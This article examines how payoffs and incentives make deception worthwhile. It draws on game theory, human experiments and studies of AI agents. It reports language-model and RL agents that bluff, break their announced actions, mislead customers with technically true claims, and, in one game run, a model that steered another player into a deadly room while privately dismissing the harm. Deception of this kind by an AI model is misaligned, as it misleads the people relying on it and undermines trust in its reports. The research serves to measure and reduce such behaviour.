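# When deception pays: incentive structure and deceptive behaviour in people and trained AI agents

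## What is deception, and what does it mean for it to pay?

Deception is behaviour that leads another party to a false belief and can benefit the deceiver. How often it happens depends partly on character and partly on incentives, meaning what the deceiver stands to gain from that false belief. Economists and psychologists have studied these incentives in people for decades, and AI researchers now run similar experiments on software agents.

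*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) shows such a gain in a simple game for AI agents. Four agents each vote once for one of four rooms, three of which hold food. The fourth is a "death room". An agent alone with food scores 2 points, two agents who share score 1 each, three or more in one room score nothing, and an agent that enters the death room loses a point. One agent learns in advance which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. If the informed agent warns everybody and the four spread over the food rooms as evenly as they can, two of them have to share, so an agent with no control over who shares can expect 1.5 points. If another agent enters the death room instead, the remaining three can each eat alone, and the informed agent scores 2, an average gain of half a point from the other agent's mistake. The informed agent can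 also score 2 honestly if it warns the others and still gets a food room to itself.

The sender is the player who knows something and sends a message, and the receiver is the player who reads it and acts. A payoff is a number for what a player gains or loses from an outcome. The chat before the vote is cheap talk, meaning that sending a message does not itself change any payoff, the messages bind no one, and no player can check them before acting. Cheap talk still matters because it can link decisions to information that only some players hold, as Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) write in a survey of experiments on the subject.

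In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own, and it can include deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) gives an example in a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only it knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target that sees this move decides whether to attack. The signaller earns 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 for the move that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. If both types always defend, nine defenders in ten are strong, so the target does best to spare them. A weak signaller then earns 2 by defending but only 1 by retreating, because retreating reveals its weakness and the target attacks. It is therefore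 an equilibrium for the signaller always to defend and the target to attack only after a retreat. A weak signaller that retreated anyway would be over-communicating, the economists' term for revealing more of the truth than self-interested equilibrium play would.

Sahbane and colleagues trained the signaller with a minimal form of reinforcement learning, in which actions followed by higher reward become more likely. Without safeguards, it learned to bluff by defending when weak, although nobody had programmed it to. Learned agents like this one get their behaviour from training rather than written rules, and they include language models, the systems behind chatbots.

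### Lying, misleading and withholding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person with the intention that this person believe it. A statement can therefore be a lie even if nobody believes it or it turns out to be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in a cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. By contrast, the traditional view holds that deception requires the other person to end up with a false belief.

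A person can deceive someone by saying only true things, which philosophers call paltering. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill for two weeks. Her answer is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she went out with him the night before.

Withholding information is harder to classify. Some philosophers count it as deception to deliberately let someone acquire a false belief, keep one, or go without a true one. The objection is that ignorance differs from error, since someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is doesn't mistakenly believe it is Riga. Whether withholding counts as deception then depends largely on what the receiver already believes. In Four Bridges, silence leaves a player who has not yet picked a room ignorant, but if the player has just announced the death room, it lets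 a mistake stand, which looks much more like deception.

Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines lying by a message's accepted meaning and deception by how the audience interprets it, so either can occur without the other. This distinction suits experiments, where a researcher with a transcript and the facts can often spot a false statement but needs some account of the receiver's beliefs to establish deception.

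### The definitions that experiments use

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues published the most exacting definition for AI systems in 2023. As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, a sender deceives a receiver about a proposition when the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the proposition, and the sender does not believe it. The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. It intends an outcome if it would be content with some other policy were that outcome guaranteed anyway. The weak signaller meets this test for intention because it defends to avoid attack, and would rather retreat if it were guaranteed that no attack would come.

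This definition avoids speculation about what goes on inside a machine, but the researcher has to know what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. Sahbane and colleagues could check every case in their toy games, but they warn that this may become intractable in larger ones. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses a looser definition, which counts any deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

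Other experimenters define deception without referring to intention. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), a language model chooses one of two actions and sends the other player a message. The trial counts as deceptive if the message indicates one action and the model takes the other. Taylor and Bergen borrowed this approach from research on animal signals because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intention to language models. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent likewise lies when its action differs from the one it announced.

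A mismatch between what an agent announces and what it does is easy to observe, but it can have innocent causes. The agent may have changed its mind, which is why Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, also collect a private plan before each announcement. The agent may also have been generous. In one of the paper's games, diners split a bill equally, and agents running the model Llama-4-Maverick regularly announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which saved everyone money.

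Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, instead measure deception by its effect on the listener. Their measure, belief misalignment, is how much further the listener's beliefs are from the facts after a conversation than before it. A language model estimates those beliefs. In one sample dialogue, a customer asks a shop's support agent about a laptop that is heavy, has a short battery life and lacks a touchscreen. The agent makes no clearly false claim, but when asked about the touchscreen, it praises a responsive panel. The customer ends up with false beliefs about three of five features. The conversation scores 0.6 on belief misalignment but 0 on a count of deceptive statements. Across 60 dialogues that people rated for deceptiveness, belief misalignment correlated with the ratings at 0.79, compared with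 0.61 for a count of falsehoods. However, an honest error by the speaker can also raise belief misalignment.

Casey and colleagues use the broadest definition, under which an agent deceives if it neither shares private information that the others need nor uses it to help them. An agent can therefore deceive just by staying silent. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) are narrower and do not count it as deception when a model leaves out irrelevant details, protects private information or openly declines to answer.

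One message from Four Bridges shows how much these definitions differ. The death room was to the east, and the informed agent was Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic. It claimed the western room and proposed that the other three players each take one of the remaining rooms, which meant one of them would go east. In a notes field hidden from the others, it wrote that "whoever takes [East] dies but that's not my problem".

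- **Message and action.** The agent announced west. So long as it then went west, there is no mismatch and no deception.
- **False statements.** Nothing in the proposal was false, so a definition restricted to statements that contradict the speaker's beliefs finds no deception either.
- **Ward and colleagues.** The player sent east acts as though the room were safe and would have avoided it on learning the truth, so there is a false belief that the sender does not share. Intention decides the matter. If the agent would have been happy to give a warning once the others were certain to spread over all four rooms, then getting them to spread was its reason for silence, and it deceived. If it would have kept quiet regardless, say because its instructions called the knowledge private, it did not.
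- **Belief misalignment.** The score rises only if the proposal made the eastern room seem safer than it had seemed before.
- **Casey and colleagues.** The agent proposed the death room to another player and gave no warning. They class the run as deceptive, under the label "lured".

The choice of definition also changes how much deception a study counts. Casey and colleagues classed 285 of 392 runs of the basic game (73 per cent) as deceptive. Only four of those fell into the categories for a false claim or a false offer to take the death room, although a run classed as luring can also contain a false claim. The 73 per cent therefore measures something different from a rate of broken promises in another game.

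### How much a broken promise pays

For games in which players announce an action before choosing one, Shi and colleagues put a number on the temptation. They call it the deception incentive:

Γᵢ(a) = maxₓ uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)

Here *a* lists the actions that all players have announced, a₋ᵢ is the same list without player *i*, *x* is any action open to player *i*, and uᵢ is that player's payoff. The formula gives the best payoff player *i* could get while everyone else keeps to their announcements, minus the payoff from keeping to its own. The result is never negative, because player *i* can always choose the action it announced. When the result is above zero, player *i* would gain by breaking its promise.

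In Four Bridges, for example, suppose the informed agent and a second player have both announced the western room, a third player has announced north, and a fourth has unwittingly announced the death room in the east. Keeping to its announcement earns the informed agent 1 point. Switching to the empty southern room earns 2, so the deception incentive is 1. If someone warns the fourth player, who then announces south instead, every food room is occupied, no switch earns more than 1, and the incentive drops to 0.

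The formula holds the other players' announcements fixed, so it leaves out any gain from having influenced them. An agent that announces an empty food room, takes it, and quietly lets another player go east has a deception incentive of zero. The formula also assumes that everyone else is honest, and the gain from deception may vanish if they break their promises too. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model faced identical opportunities. Their results therefore concern the willingness to abandon a stated position, which may differ from the willingness to make up a false one.

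Whether deception in the wider sense pays depends on three features of the situation. The first is conflict of interest, or how far the best action for the sender differs from the best action for the receiver. If the rooms held unlimited food, the informed agent would lose nothing by giving a warning. Formal models often reduce the conflict to a single number, the bias, which is the amount by which the sender's preferred action exceeds the receiver's. The second is belief dependence, which means that the receiver's beliefs affect the sender's payoff by changing what the receiver does. Once the other players have cast their final votes, the informed agent gains nothing from a false statement about the eastern room. The third is repeated play, in which the same parties meet over several rounds and can react to what happened earlier. A player whom the informed agent has already lured into the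 death room has good reason to ignore its next suggestion.

### Rewards in training and payoffs in a prompt

An incentive can reach a learned agent through training or through a prompt, the text that a language model receives before it responds. In the war game, the payoff was a reward during training, which changed the agent by making moves that scored well more likely afterwards. In Four Bridges, the prompt listed the scores and told each agent to maximise its own, but the scores did not change any of the models. People in laboratory games also read about their payoffs, and they usually receive the money as well.

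A described payoff can affect a model only through what earlier training taught it to do with such descriptions, which may be very little. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares incentives built into the scoring of a task, such as a penalty subtracted from the result, with sentences such as "you are graded on accuracy". The built-in incentives had 2.3 to 18 times the effect of the sentences, which did almost nothing. Neither kind involved retraining, so the form matters a great deal even among described incentives. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests seven models with pairs of prompts that differ only in what success would bring about, for example how many lives it would save. Judges who could not see the promised outcome compared the resulting essays and translations. The models did not reliably produce better work for the outcomes they preferred.

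People, too, choose differently when they read about payoffs than when they learn them through experience. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) looks for a similar difference in 20 language models by presenting the same gambles either as explicit descriptions or as lists of past payoffs. Putting a list of past payoffs in a prompt is still quite different from training, because it leaves the model itself unchanged.

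Abdulhai and colleagues come closer to comparing the two routes, training and prompting, in a task where a seller tries to bring a buyer to a house viewing. Reinforcement learning with a reward for low belief misalignment cut a small Llama model's misalignment score from 0.42 to 0.11, but its task success also fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Prompting models to be truthful lowered a Gemma model's score from 0.48 to 0.33 but raised a larger Llama model's from 0.67 to 0.75. The comparison is loose because the models differ and an instruction to be truthful is not a payoff. It does show that such an instruction can fail or backfire on a task where a training reward lowers misalignment.

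Evidence about one route therefore may not settle questions about the other. A model that ignores a line about bonuses might still learn to deceive if training rewarded deception. When a model deceives in a described game, it may be responding to the points or continuing a familiar kind of story in which players keep their secrets. Casey and colleagues speculate that both routes contributed to what they observed, with human writing supplying the pattern of deceptive behaviour and later training strengthening it wherever it was rewarded. A game with payoffs only in the prompt cannot separate the effects of the two routes.

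## When does game theory say a lie is worth telling?

Game theorists judge a lie by its expected payoff, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. In this narrow sense, a lie is worth telling if it earns more on average than the truth would. A used-car sale shows how conflict of interest, belief dependence and repeated play each affect the expected payoff.

### A car sale

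Suppose a seller knows that her car's gearbox is about to fail, and the buyer doesn't. If she admits the fault, he pays a reduced price and she makes a profit of 2. If she claims the car is sound and he believes her, he pays the full price and she makes 5. If he doesn't believe her, he walks away, and she makes 1 by selling the car for parts.

Let p be the probability that the buyer believes the lie. Lying then earns 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, on average. That exceeds the 2 from honesty whenever p is above 1/4. The threshold is this low because the seller risks only 1 to gain 3.

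A warranty would bring her interests closer to the buyer's. Suppose she has to pay w towards the repair if he buys the car without knowing about the fault. A believed lie now earns her 5 − w, and she gains by lying only if p is above 1/(4 − w). With w at 2, the buyer would have to believe her more than half the time. With w at 3, a believed lie earns 2, the same as honesty, so she can't gain by lying however likely he is to believe her. If w is above 3, she wants him to know about the gearbox.

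The seller also gains from lying only if the buyer's beliefs affect what he does. The difference between 5 and 1 depends entirely on whether he buys or walks away. If he has already signed a contract at a fixed price, with no warranty, she earns the same whatever he thinks of the gearbox, so lying gains her nothing.

Now suppose the seller is a dealer who regularly sells faulty cars to the same garage. The garage discovers every lie after the sale, and after the first one it never trusts her again, which leaves her with 1 per sale. The discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 at the next sale is worth to her today. It is below 1 because she prefers money sooner, or because the next sale may never happen. Her two options are worth:

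- Permanent honesty: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)
- A believed lie now, then distrust: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Honesty is at least as good as lying when δ is 3/4 or more. The lie gains the dealer 3 at once and loses 1 in every later sale, and at δ = 3/4 those later losses are worth exactly 3 today. If δ is the chance of another sale, the dealer must expect at least three more sales for honesty to be at least as good.

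Whether a lie pays depends on the chance of discovery as well as on patience. If the garage catches each lie only with probability q, the threshold rises to 3/(3 + q), which is about 0.86 when it catches half of them. If both sides know that a sale is the last one, the dealer has no future trust to lose, so the calculation for a single sale applies again.

### A robot that decides when to deceive

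*Acting Deceptively*, by Wagner and Arkin at Georgia Tech, also uses conflict and dependence as the two conditions in its rule for when a robot should deceive. Its running example is a valuable robot on a military base that enemy soldiers are about to overrun. The robot has to hide and could leave a false trail.

They borrow a definition from biology, that deception is a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. If the two parties wanted the same outcome, a true message would serve both, so a false one implies conflict. For the deceiver to benefit, its payoff must depend on what the other party, whom they call the mark, does next.

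To measure both conditions, they use interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology that explains how people treat each other by how each can benefit or harm the other. The theory represents a situation as a table of payoffs for every pair of actions and places it in a four-dimensional space. Two of the dimensions matter here. Interdependence is how much each party's payoff varies with the other's action. Correspondence is how far the parties' payoffs rise and fall together, from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for pure conflict.

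The robot builds the payoff table from its models of itself and the mark, then computes the two measures. The situation warrants deception if interdependence is above 0.49 and correspondence is below −0.33. Wagner and Arkin applied the rule to five standard games:

| Game | Interdependence | Correspondence | Deception warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative: both do best by working together | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
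| Competitive: one side's gain is the other's loss | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust: cooperation is best unless the other side may refuse | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma: each gains by exploiting a cooperative partner | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken: each chooses between a safe action and a risky one | 1.0 | 0.2 | Borderline |

These answers fit common sense, but they are weak evidence for the particular cutoffs. Wagner and Arkin describe the cutoffs as constants to set for each application, and 0.49 lies just below the competitive game's score of 0.5. Chicken has the same two scores as the trust game, so the answer under the rule would be a plain "no". Wagner and Arkin call Chicken borderline because the answer changes with how much a player can win by taking the risky action. They write that only psychological experiments could show whether people deceive in the situations the rule picks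 out.

In a simulation with 1,000 random payoff tables, 19.1 per cent met both conditions. An agent that deceived in those cases earned significantly more than one that never did, even when only 80 per cent of its deceptions worked. But the simulation gave the mark a false payoff table directly, so it measured what successful deception is worth without testing how a robot could achieve it.

In one experiment, a small wheeled robot hid from another in one of three places. Coloured markers stood along the routes, and the hider had learned from ten practice runs to each place which markers it tended to knock over on the way. To deceive the seeker, it chose a hiding place, knocked over the markers that suggested a different one, and then changed course. The seeker, which had done its own practice runs, searched the place that the fallen markers made most likely.

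The deception succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, only slightly more than the 13 or so expected if the seeker had chosen at random. The stronger evidence is that the seeker was fooled all 13 times the hider produced the intended pattern of markers. All five failures occurred because the hider knocked over the wrong markers or none. The trials tested how to deceive but not when to, because hide-and-seek is pure conflict and the hider never faced a situation where following the rule would have meant being honest.

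A separate simulation varied what the hider knew about the seeker. The hider could create false tracks, sounds or heat signatures, and it could ask up to three questions about the seeker's sensors, which the seeker always answered truthfully. Deception succeeded 78 per cent of the time when the hider asked no questions and 95 per cent when it asked three.

The approach assumes an unsuspecting mark. The seeker treats fallen markers as honest evidence and picks the best action given what it believes. Each encounter is independent, so the seeker can't learn from having been fooled. Its model also doesn't account for the hiding robot's reason to leave a false trail. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that they did not study marks that model the deceiver. The car sale example has the same limitation. It takes the probability that the buyer believes the seller as given, but a buyer who knows what the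 seller stands to gain will choose how far to believe her.

### When the receiver knows the incentives

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyses cheap talk between a better-informed sender and a receiver who understands the sender's incentives. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) works through the version with quadratic payoffs, where a player's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action taken and the action that player wants.

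Imagine a broker who knows a car's true condition and advises a buyer on what to offer. The condition, ω, lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the offer, a, is on the same scale. The buyer wants the offer to match the condition. The broker wants it to be higher by the bias b, enough to please the car's owner without driving the client away. Their payoffs are:

- Buyer: −(a − ω)²
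- Broker: −(a − ω − b)²

Complete honesty is not an equilibrium. If the buyer believed every report, the broker would report ω + b. If the buyer expected this and subtracted b, the broker would add another b, and near the top of the scale he would run out of higher values to report.

Vague statements can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the true value. With quadratic payoffs, the interval lengths can be derived in three steps.

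1. On hearing that the condition lies between two boundaries, the buyer offers the midpoint, which is the average condition in that interval.
2. A broker whose car lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between naming the lower one and the upper one. Otherwise brokers with cars just beside the boundary would also prefer the other interval. The broker's ideal offer must therefore be equally far from both midpoints.
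3. Call the boundary t, the length of the interval below it ℓ₁ and the length of the one above it ℓ₂. The midpoints are t − ℓ₁/2 and t + ℓ₂/2, and the ideal offer t + b lies halfway between them. It follows that ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4b.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. The broker is always tempted to exaggerate, so higher claims have to be vaguer to remain believable. The lengths of the N intervals must add up to 1, so the first has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N. N can be any number for which this length is positive.

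At b = 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, of lengths 0.26 and 0.74. The broker says "poor" for any car below 0.26 and "good" for any car above it, and the buyer offers 0.13 or 0.63. For a car at exactly 0.26, the broker would like an offer of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both offers. Three intervals are impossible because the first would need a negative length. At b = 0.04, the most informative equilibrium has four intervals, of lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the largest possible number of intervals, −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. Once b reaches 1/4, only one interval remains and the buyer learns nothing from what the broker says.

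At every level of bias, there is an equilibrium in which the broker's advice carries no information, which economists call babbling. The broker has no reason to give informative advice if the buyer ignores it, and the buyer has no reason to follow advice that is uninformative. The interval lengths therefore limit how much the broker can reveal in equilibrium, but they don't determine how much the broker will reveal. People in laboratory experiments often reveal more than this limit. Senders trained by reinforcement learning have become less informative as the bias grew.

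The limit depends on the sender being able to exaggerate slightly. Suppose the car's condition can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The smallest lie then moves the offer by 1/4, which is more than a slightly biased broker wants, so complete honesty is an equilibrium for any bias up to 1/8. In Wolitzky's example the bias is 3/16, and honesty fails because a broker with a worthless car misses his ideal offer by 3/16 if he tells the truth but by only 1/16 if he claims a condition of 1/4.

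In all these equilibria the buyer's offers are right on average. The buyer knows that "good" covers every car from 0.26 upwards, and so offers 0.63 for any car described that way. This is far too high for a car at 0.30 and far too low for one at 0.95, but the errors cancel out.

The broker's bias therefore gains him nothing and limits what he can communicate. At b = 0.12, his average loss in the two-interval equilibrium is about 0.050. If he could commit to complete honesty, the offer would always match the condition, and his loss would be b², or about 0.014. For this reason, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, call the incentive to deceive in this model self-defeating.

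They also distinguish false beliefs from imprecise ones, and say that bluffing in poker creates the imprecise kind. The weak signaller's bluff in the war game would also create an imprecise belief, because the target knows the odds, but a definition that infers beliefs from actions still counts that bluff as deception.

Greater conflict doesn't always make lying more profitable. Wolitzky notes that in a game of pure conflict, every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling, because the receiver has no reason to listen. Yet Wagner and Arkin's rule favours deception most strongly in these games. A seeker that understood hide-and-seek would ignore any trail the hider could lay without lowering its own payoff. The two results are compatible because Wolitzky's assumes a receiver who understands the game, and so knows the sender has a motive to lie, while Wagner and Arkin's rule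 doesn't.

### Trusting receivers and costly lies

Deception reappears when some receivers take claims literally. Kartik and colleagues' main example is a financial analyst who advises a market of investors. The true value of a stock is x, and the analyst wants the average investor to act as though it were x + b. Suppose a fraction q of investors believe whatever the analyst announces, while the rest know how much analysts exaggerate and correct for it.

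If the analyst announces m, the credulous investors act on m and the sophisticated ones work out x. The average response is qm + (1 − q)x, which equals x + b when m = x + b/q. With a bias of 0.12 and half the investors credulous, the analyst overstates the value by 0.24. If only a tenth are credulous, the overstatement grows to 1.2, because a smaller group has to be misled further to move the average as much. The analyst gets the average response he wants, and only the credulous investors lose.

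This bears on rules that require financial firms to separate their research from their investment banking. If every investor were sophisticated, bias would only hurt the firm's credibility, and the firm would want the separation anyway. When some investors are credulous, the firm profits from the bias and may not give it up unless the law requires it. The result assumes that there is no highest possible value, since a maximum would eventually limit exaggeration.

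Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, keeps the scale from 0 to 1 and adds a cost for lying. The cost might be a fine after an audit, the effort of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying. With a fixed cost c for lying, the lie in the original car sale would need a (1 + c)/4 chance of being believed, up from 1/4, so at c = 3 it would never be worth telling. Kartik's cost instead grows with the size of the lie. In his main example, claiming a condition of m when the truth is ω costs the sender k(m − ω)², where k scales the cost.

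In the equilibrium he describes, almost every sender exaggerates and the receiver corrects for it. When the broker has b = 0.12 and k = 1, he makes a different claim for each condition below about 0.83. Most of these claims are too high by almost 0.12, so the buyer subtracts the excess and offers what the car is worth. All the better cars get the top claim of 1, and the buyer offers about 0.92 for them. If lying carried no penalty, the broker could credibly tell the buyer only "poor" or "good".

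The broker bears the cost of lying even though the lies fool nobody, because the buyer expects exaggeration and would take an honest report to mean the car was worse than it is. The exaggeration settles near b/k, where the benefit of pushing the offer up a little further equals the cost of a slightly bigger lie. Raising k brings the claims closer to the truth. As k falls towards zero, more cars get the top claim, and the broker's advice becomes as uninformative as free talk. An observer who counted false statements would find lies nearly everywhere in this equilibrium, even though no buyers are systematically mistaken.

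Kartik also shows that the risk that the receiver is credulous works like a cost of lying. If the receiver takes claims literally with probability q, the sender behaves as though k were q/(1 − q). This happens because a large exaggeration can push a credulous receiver further than even the sender wants.

### Building and spending credibility

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. Words alone can't establish reliability, so senders become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes when a sender benefits from exploiting that reputation.

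Suppose the car dealer has no scruples and exactly two sales left to the garage, the second with payoffs s times as large as the first. If she lies in the first sale, she makes 5 and then, as a known liar, s in the second, for a total worth 5 + δs today. If she is honest first and lies second, her total is worth 2 + 5δs, provided that the garage still believes her. Waiting to lie is better whenever δs is above 3/4. With δ at 0.9 and two equal sales (s = 1), she tells the truth in the first sale so that she can lie in the second, and the garage can't distinguish her first sale from an honest dealer's.

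If the garage knew the dealer was dishonest, it would never believe her in the final sale, so it has to think she might be honest by character. Telling the truth in the first sale makes her more credible only to the extent that a dishonest dealer might have lied. Suppose half of all dealers are honest. If every dishonest dealer tells the truth in the first sale, the garage learns nothing from a truthful report and still puts the chance that she is honest at one half. If half of the dishonest dealers lie, a dealer who tells the truth has a two-thirds chance of being honest.

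In a relationship with no fixed end, the temptation to lie comes with unusually large sales. At δ = 0.9, keeping the garage's trust is worth 9 to the dealer, because it earns her an extra 1 in every future sale. Lying about an ordinary sale gains her only 3. But lying about a fleet order with payoffs more than three times the usual size gains her more than 9, so she does better by lying even if she has a long record of honesty. That record is then poor evidence of how she will behave, because none of her earlier sales offered the same temptation.

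A known end date poses a further problem for reputation. The dealer has no reason to protect their reputation in the last sale, so the garage doesn't trust them then. The dealer therefore has no trust to protect in the sale before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs is enough to stop this reasoning from holding and make reputation worth building. They studied a chain store that faces a fixed series of possible competitors.

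### Opponents who learn by counting

So far the receiver has used the sender's past behaviour to judge their character. Many learners, human and artificial, simply assume that a player will go on behaving as before. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a strategic player can gain from such an opponent. Its everyday example is the pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money.

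The opponent in their model is a count-based learner, which chooses based only on how often the other player has taken each action. The main example is a learner that always picks the action that would have earned the most against all the other player's past actions. This is the best response to a player who draws actions at random from a fixed distribution, which the strategic player does not do.

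Ahmadi and colleagues define honest play as following a fixed strategy that the opponent knows. The strategy may be random, such as choosing between two actions with equal probability, because they don't consider unpredictability alone deceptive. The deception bonus is the most the strategic player can earn against the learner over all rounds, minus what the best honest strategy would earn.

One example is a guessing game. The strategic player chooses A or B, and the learner guesses which. The learner gains 1 from the strategic player for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, but can also sit out for a negligible gain. Under honest play, the strategic player's best option is to choose at random with equal odds. The learner then sits out, and the strategic player earns nothing.

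Suppose now that the strategic player alternates, starting with B. In the first round the learner has no record, so it guesses A by default and is wrong. In the second round the record contains only a B, so the learner guesses B, and the strategic player chooses A. The learner sits out the third round because the counts are equal, and the strategic player chooses B again. B is now ahead, so the learner guesses B in the fourth round, but the strategic player chooses A. The strategic player keeps winning every second round, which gives it 6 points after ten rounds and a bonus that grows for as long as the game lasts. Nobody has made a false statement, and the learner's counts are accurate, but it loses because it ignores the order of the moves.

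Other games offer no bonus. If one action is always best for the learner, it takes that action regardless of the record, so manipulating its expectations is pointless. Belief dependence therefore matters even in a game without messages.

The gain from deception also depends on how much the players' interests conflict. Ahmadi and colleagues generated random games and ran 500 trials for each setting. The average bonus was low when the two players' payoffs were independent of each other and much larger when one player's gain was the other's loss. Pure conflict therefore makes deception more rewarding against an opponent who simply extrapolates from the past, but an opponent who understands the incentives would stop listening.

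Finding the best deceptive plan can be much harder than knowing that one exists. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even approximating the best payoff against this learner is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. One of their games has only five actions, yet the strategic player needs 12,900 rounds of preparation before the learner makes the one move worth exploiting. The task becomes manageable when the game has few actions or the learner remembers only a few recent rounds.

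Whether repeated play discourages deception depends on how the other side responds to past lies. Honesty is profitable for a patient dealer when the garage never forgives a lie. The count-based learner records every move but does not punish deception, so each additional round is another opportunity to exploit it. More careful learning rules can remove this advantage, and Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work identifying a class of rules against which no deception bonus is possible.

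## Which payoffs make people lie?

People in experiments care about what happens to the other player as well as about their own payoffs, although game theorists usually assume that players care only about their own. Many people also dislike lying, even when it would pay. Economists try to separate these motives by changing one payoff at a time and counting how many people lie.

### Lies at the receiver's expense

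Much of this research builds on an experiment that Gneezy (2005) reported in *Deception*. He paired strangers for a single round. The sender saw how much two options, A and B, would pay each player. A always paid the receiver more, and B always paid the sender more. The sender then chose between two messages, one saying that A would earn the receiver more money and the other, which was a lie, saying that B would. The receiver, who knew none of the amounts, then picked an option.

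Receivers couldn't tell whether the sender had any reason to mislead them, and most took the advice. In all, 78 per cent followed the message, and 82 per cent of the senders whom Gneezy asked expected this. He ran three versions with 75 pairs in each:

| Version | A pays sender / receiver | B pays sender / receiver | Senders who lied | People who chose B directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 / $6 | $6 / $5 | 36% | 66% |
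| 2 | $5 / $15 | $6 / $5 | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | $5 / $15 | $15 / $5 | 52% | 90% |

In the first two versions, a successful lie gained the sender $1. When the receiver's loss rose from $1 to $10, the share of senders who lied fell by half. In the third version, the receiver still lost $10 but the sender gained $10, and the share tripled. A sender who cared only about money and expected the receiver to follow the message would have lied in all three versions.

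The last column comes from a separate group who sent no messages and instead chose which option to impose on somebody else. Each choice took effect with a probability of 80 per cent, to match the chance that a receiver would follow the sender's advice. In every version, the share of people who imposed option B was 25 to 38 percentage points higher than the share who lied to get it, which suggests that many people who would take money from a stranger would not lie to get it.

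Gneezy concluded that people are selfish but care how much their lie costs the other side. He also argued, partly from questionnaires, that they lie more readily to a wealthy party, such as an insurer, because they take its loss less seriously.

### Two kinds of sender?

Hurkens and Kartik (2009), in *Would I Lie to You?*, pointed out that Gneezy's figures also fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the outcome of lying. On this account, a bigger loss for the receiver would reduce the number of people who want option B, but would not affect whether those who still want it are willing to lie.

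The direct choices, shown in the last column, give the share of people who want option B. If 53 per cent of people are willing to lie, and they want B as often as anybody else does, the share of liars in the three versions should be 53 per cent of those figures, or 35, 22 and 48 per cent. Gneezy observed 36, 17 and 52 per cent. With only 75 senders in each version, chance could easily produce differences of that size.

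The two accounts predict different responses to a larger prize. If Hurkens and Kartik are right, someone who tells the truth despite preferring the dishonest outcome won't lie for a larger prize. They ran similar experiments and again could not reject this hypothesis, although their participants behaved quite differently from Gneezy's.

Failing to reject the hypothesis that people divide strictly into two types is weak support for it, particularly in small samples where each person makes a single choice. Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, tested the hypothesis more directly by varying how much money honesty would cost. They found that the preference for truthfulness differs by degrees between people and also varies within the same person. This counts against a strict division, though a large group who rarely lie and another who readily do may still be a fair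 approximation.

Attempts to say who belongs to which group have had mixed success. Dreber and Johannesson (2008) reported that 55 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women sent false messages in a sender-receiver game. Two later attempts to replicate the result failed, according to *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019). That paper's meta-analysis of 565 experiments and about 44,000 choices does link dishonesty to gender and age. But another meta-analysis it cites, by Capraro, suggests that the gender difference in sender-receiver games depends on how the liar's reward compares with the effect on the other player.

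Counting false messages misses some attempts to deceive. Sutter (2009) repeated Gneezy's experiment and asked senders which option they expected the receiver to choose. A significant number had tried to deceive by telling the truth, because they expected the receiver to disbelieve it and choose the wrong option.

### Lies that benefit both sides

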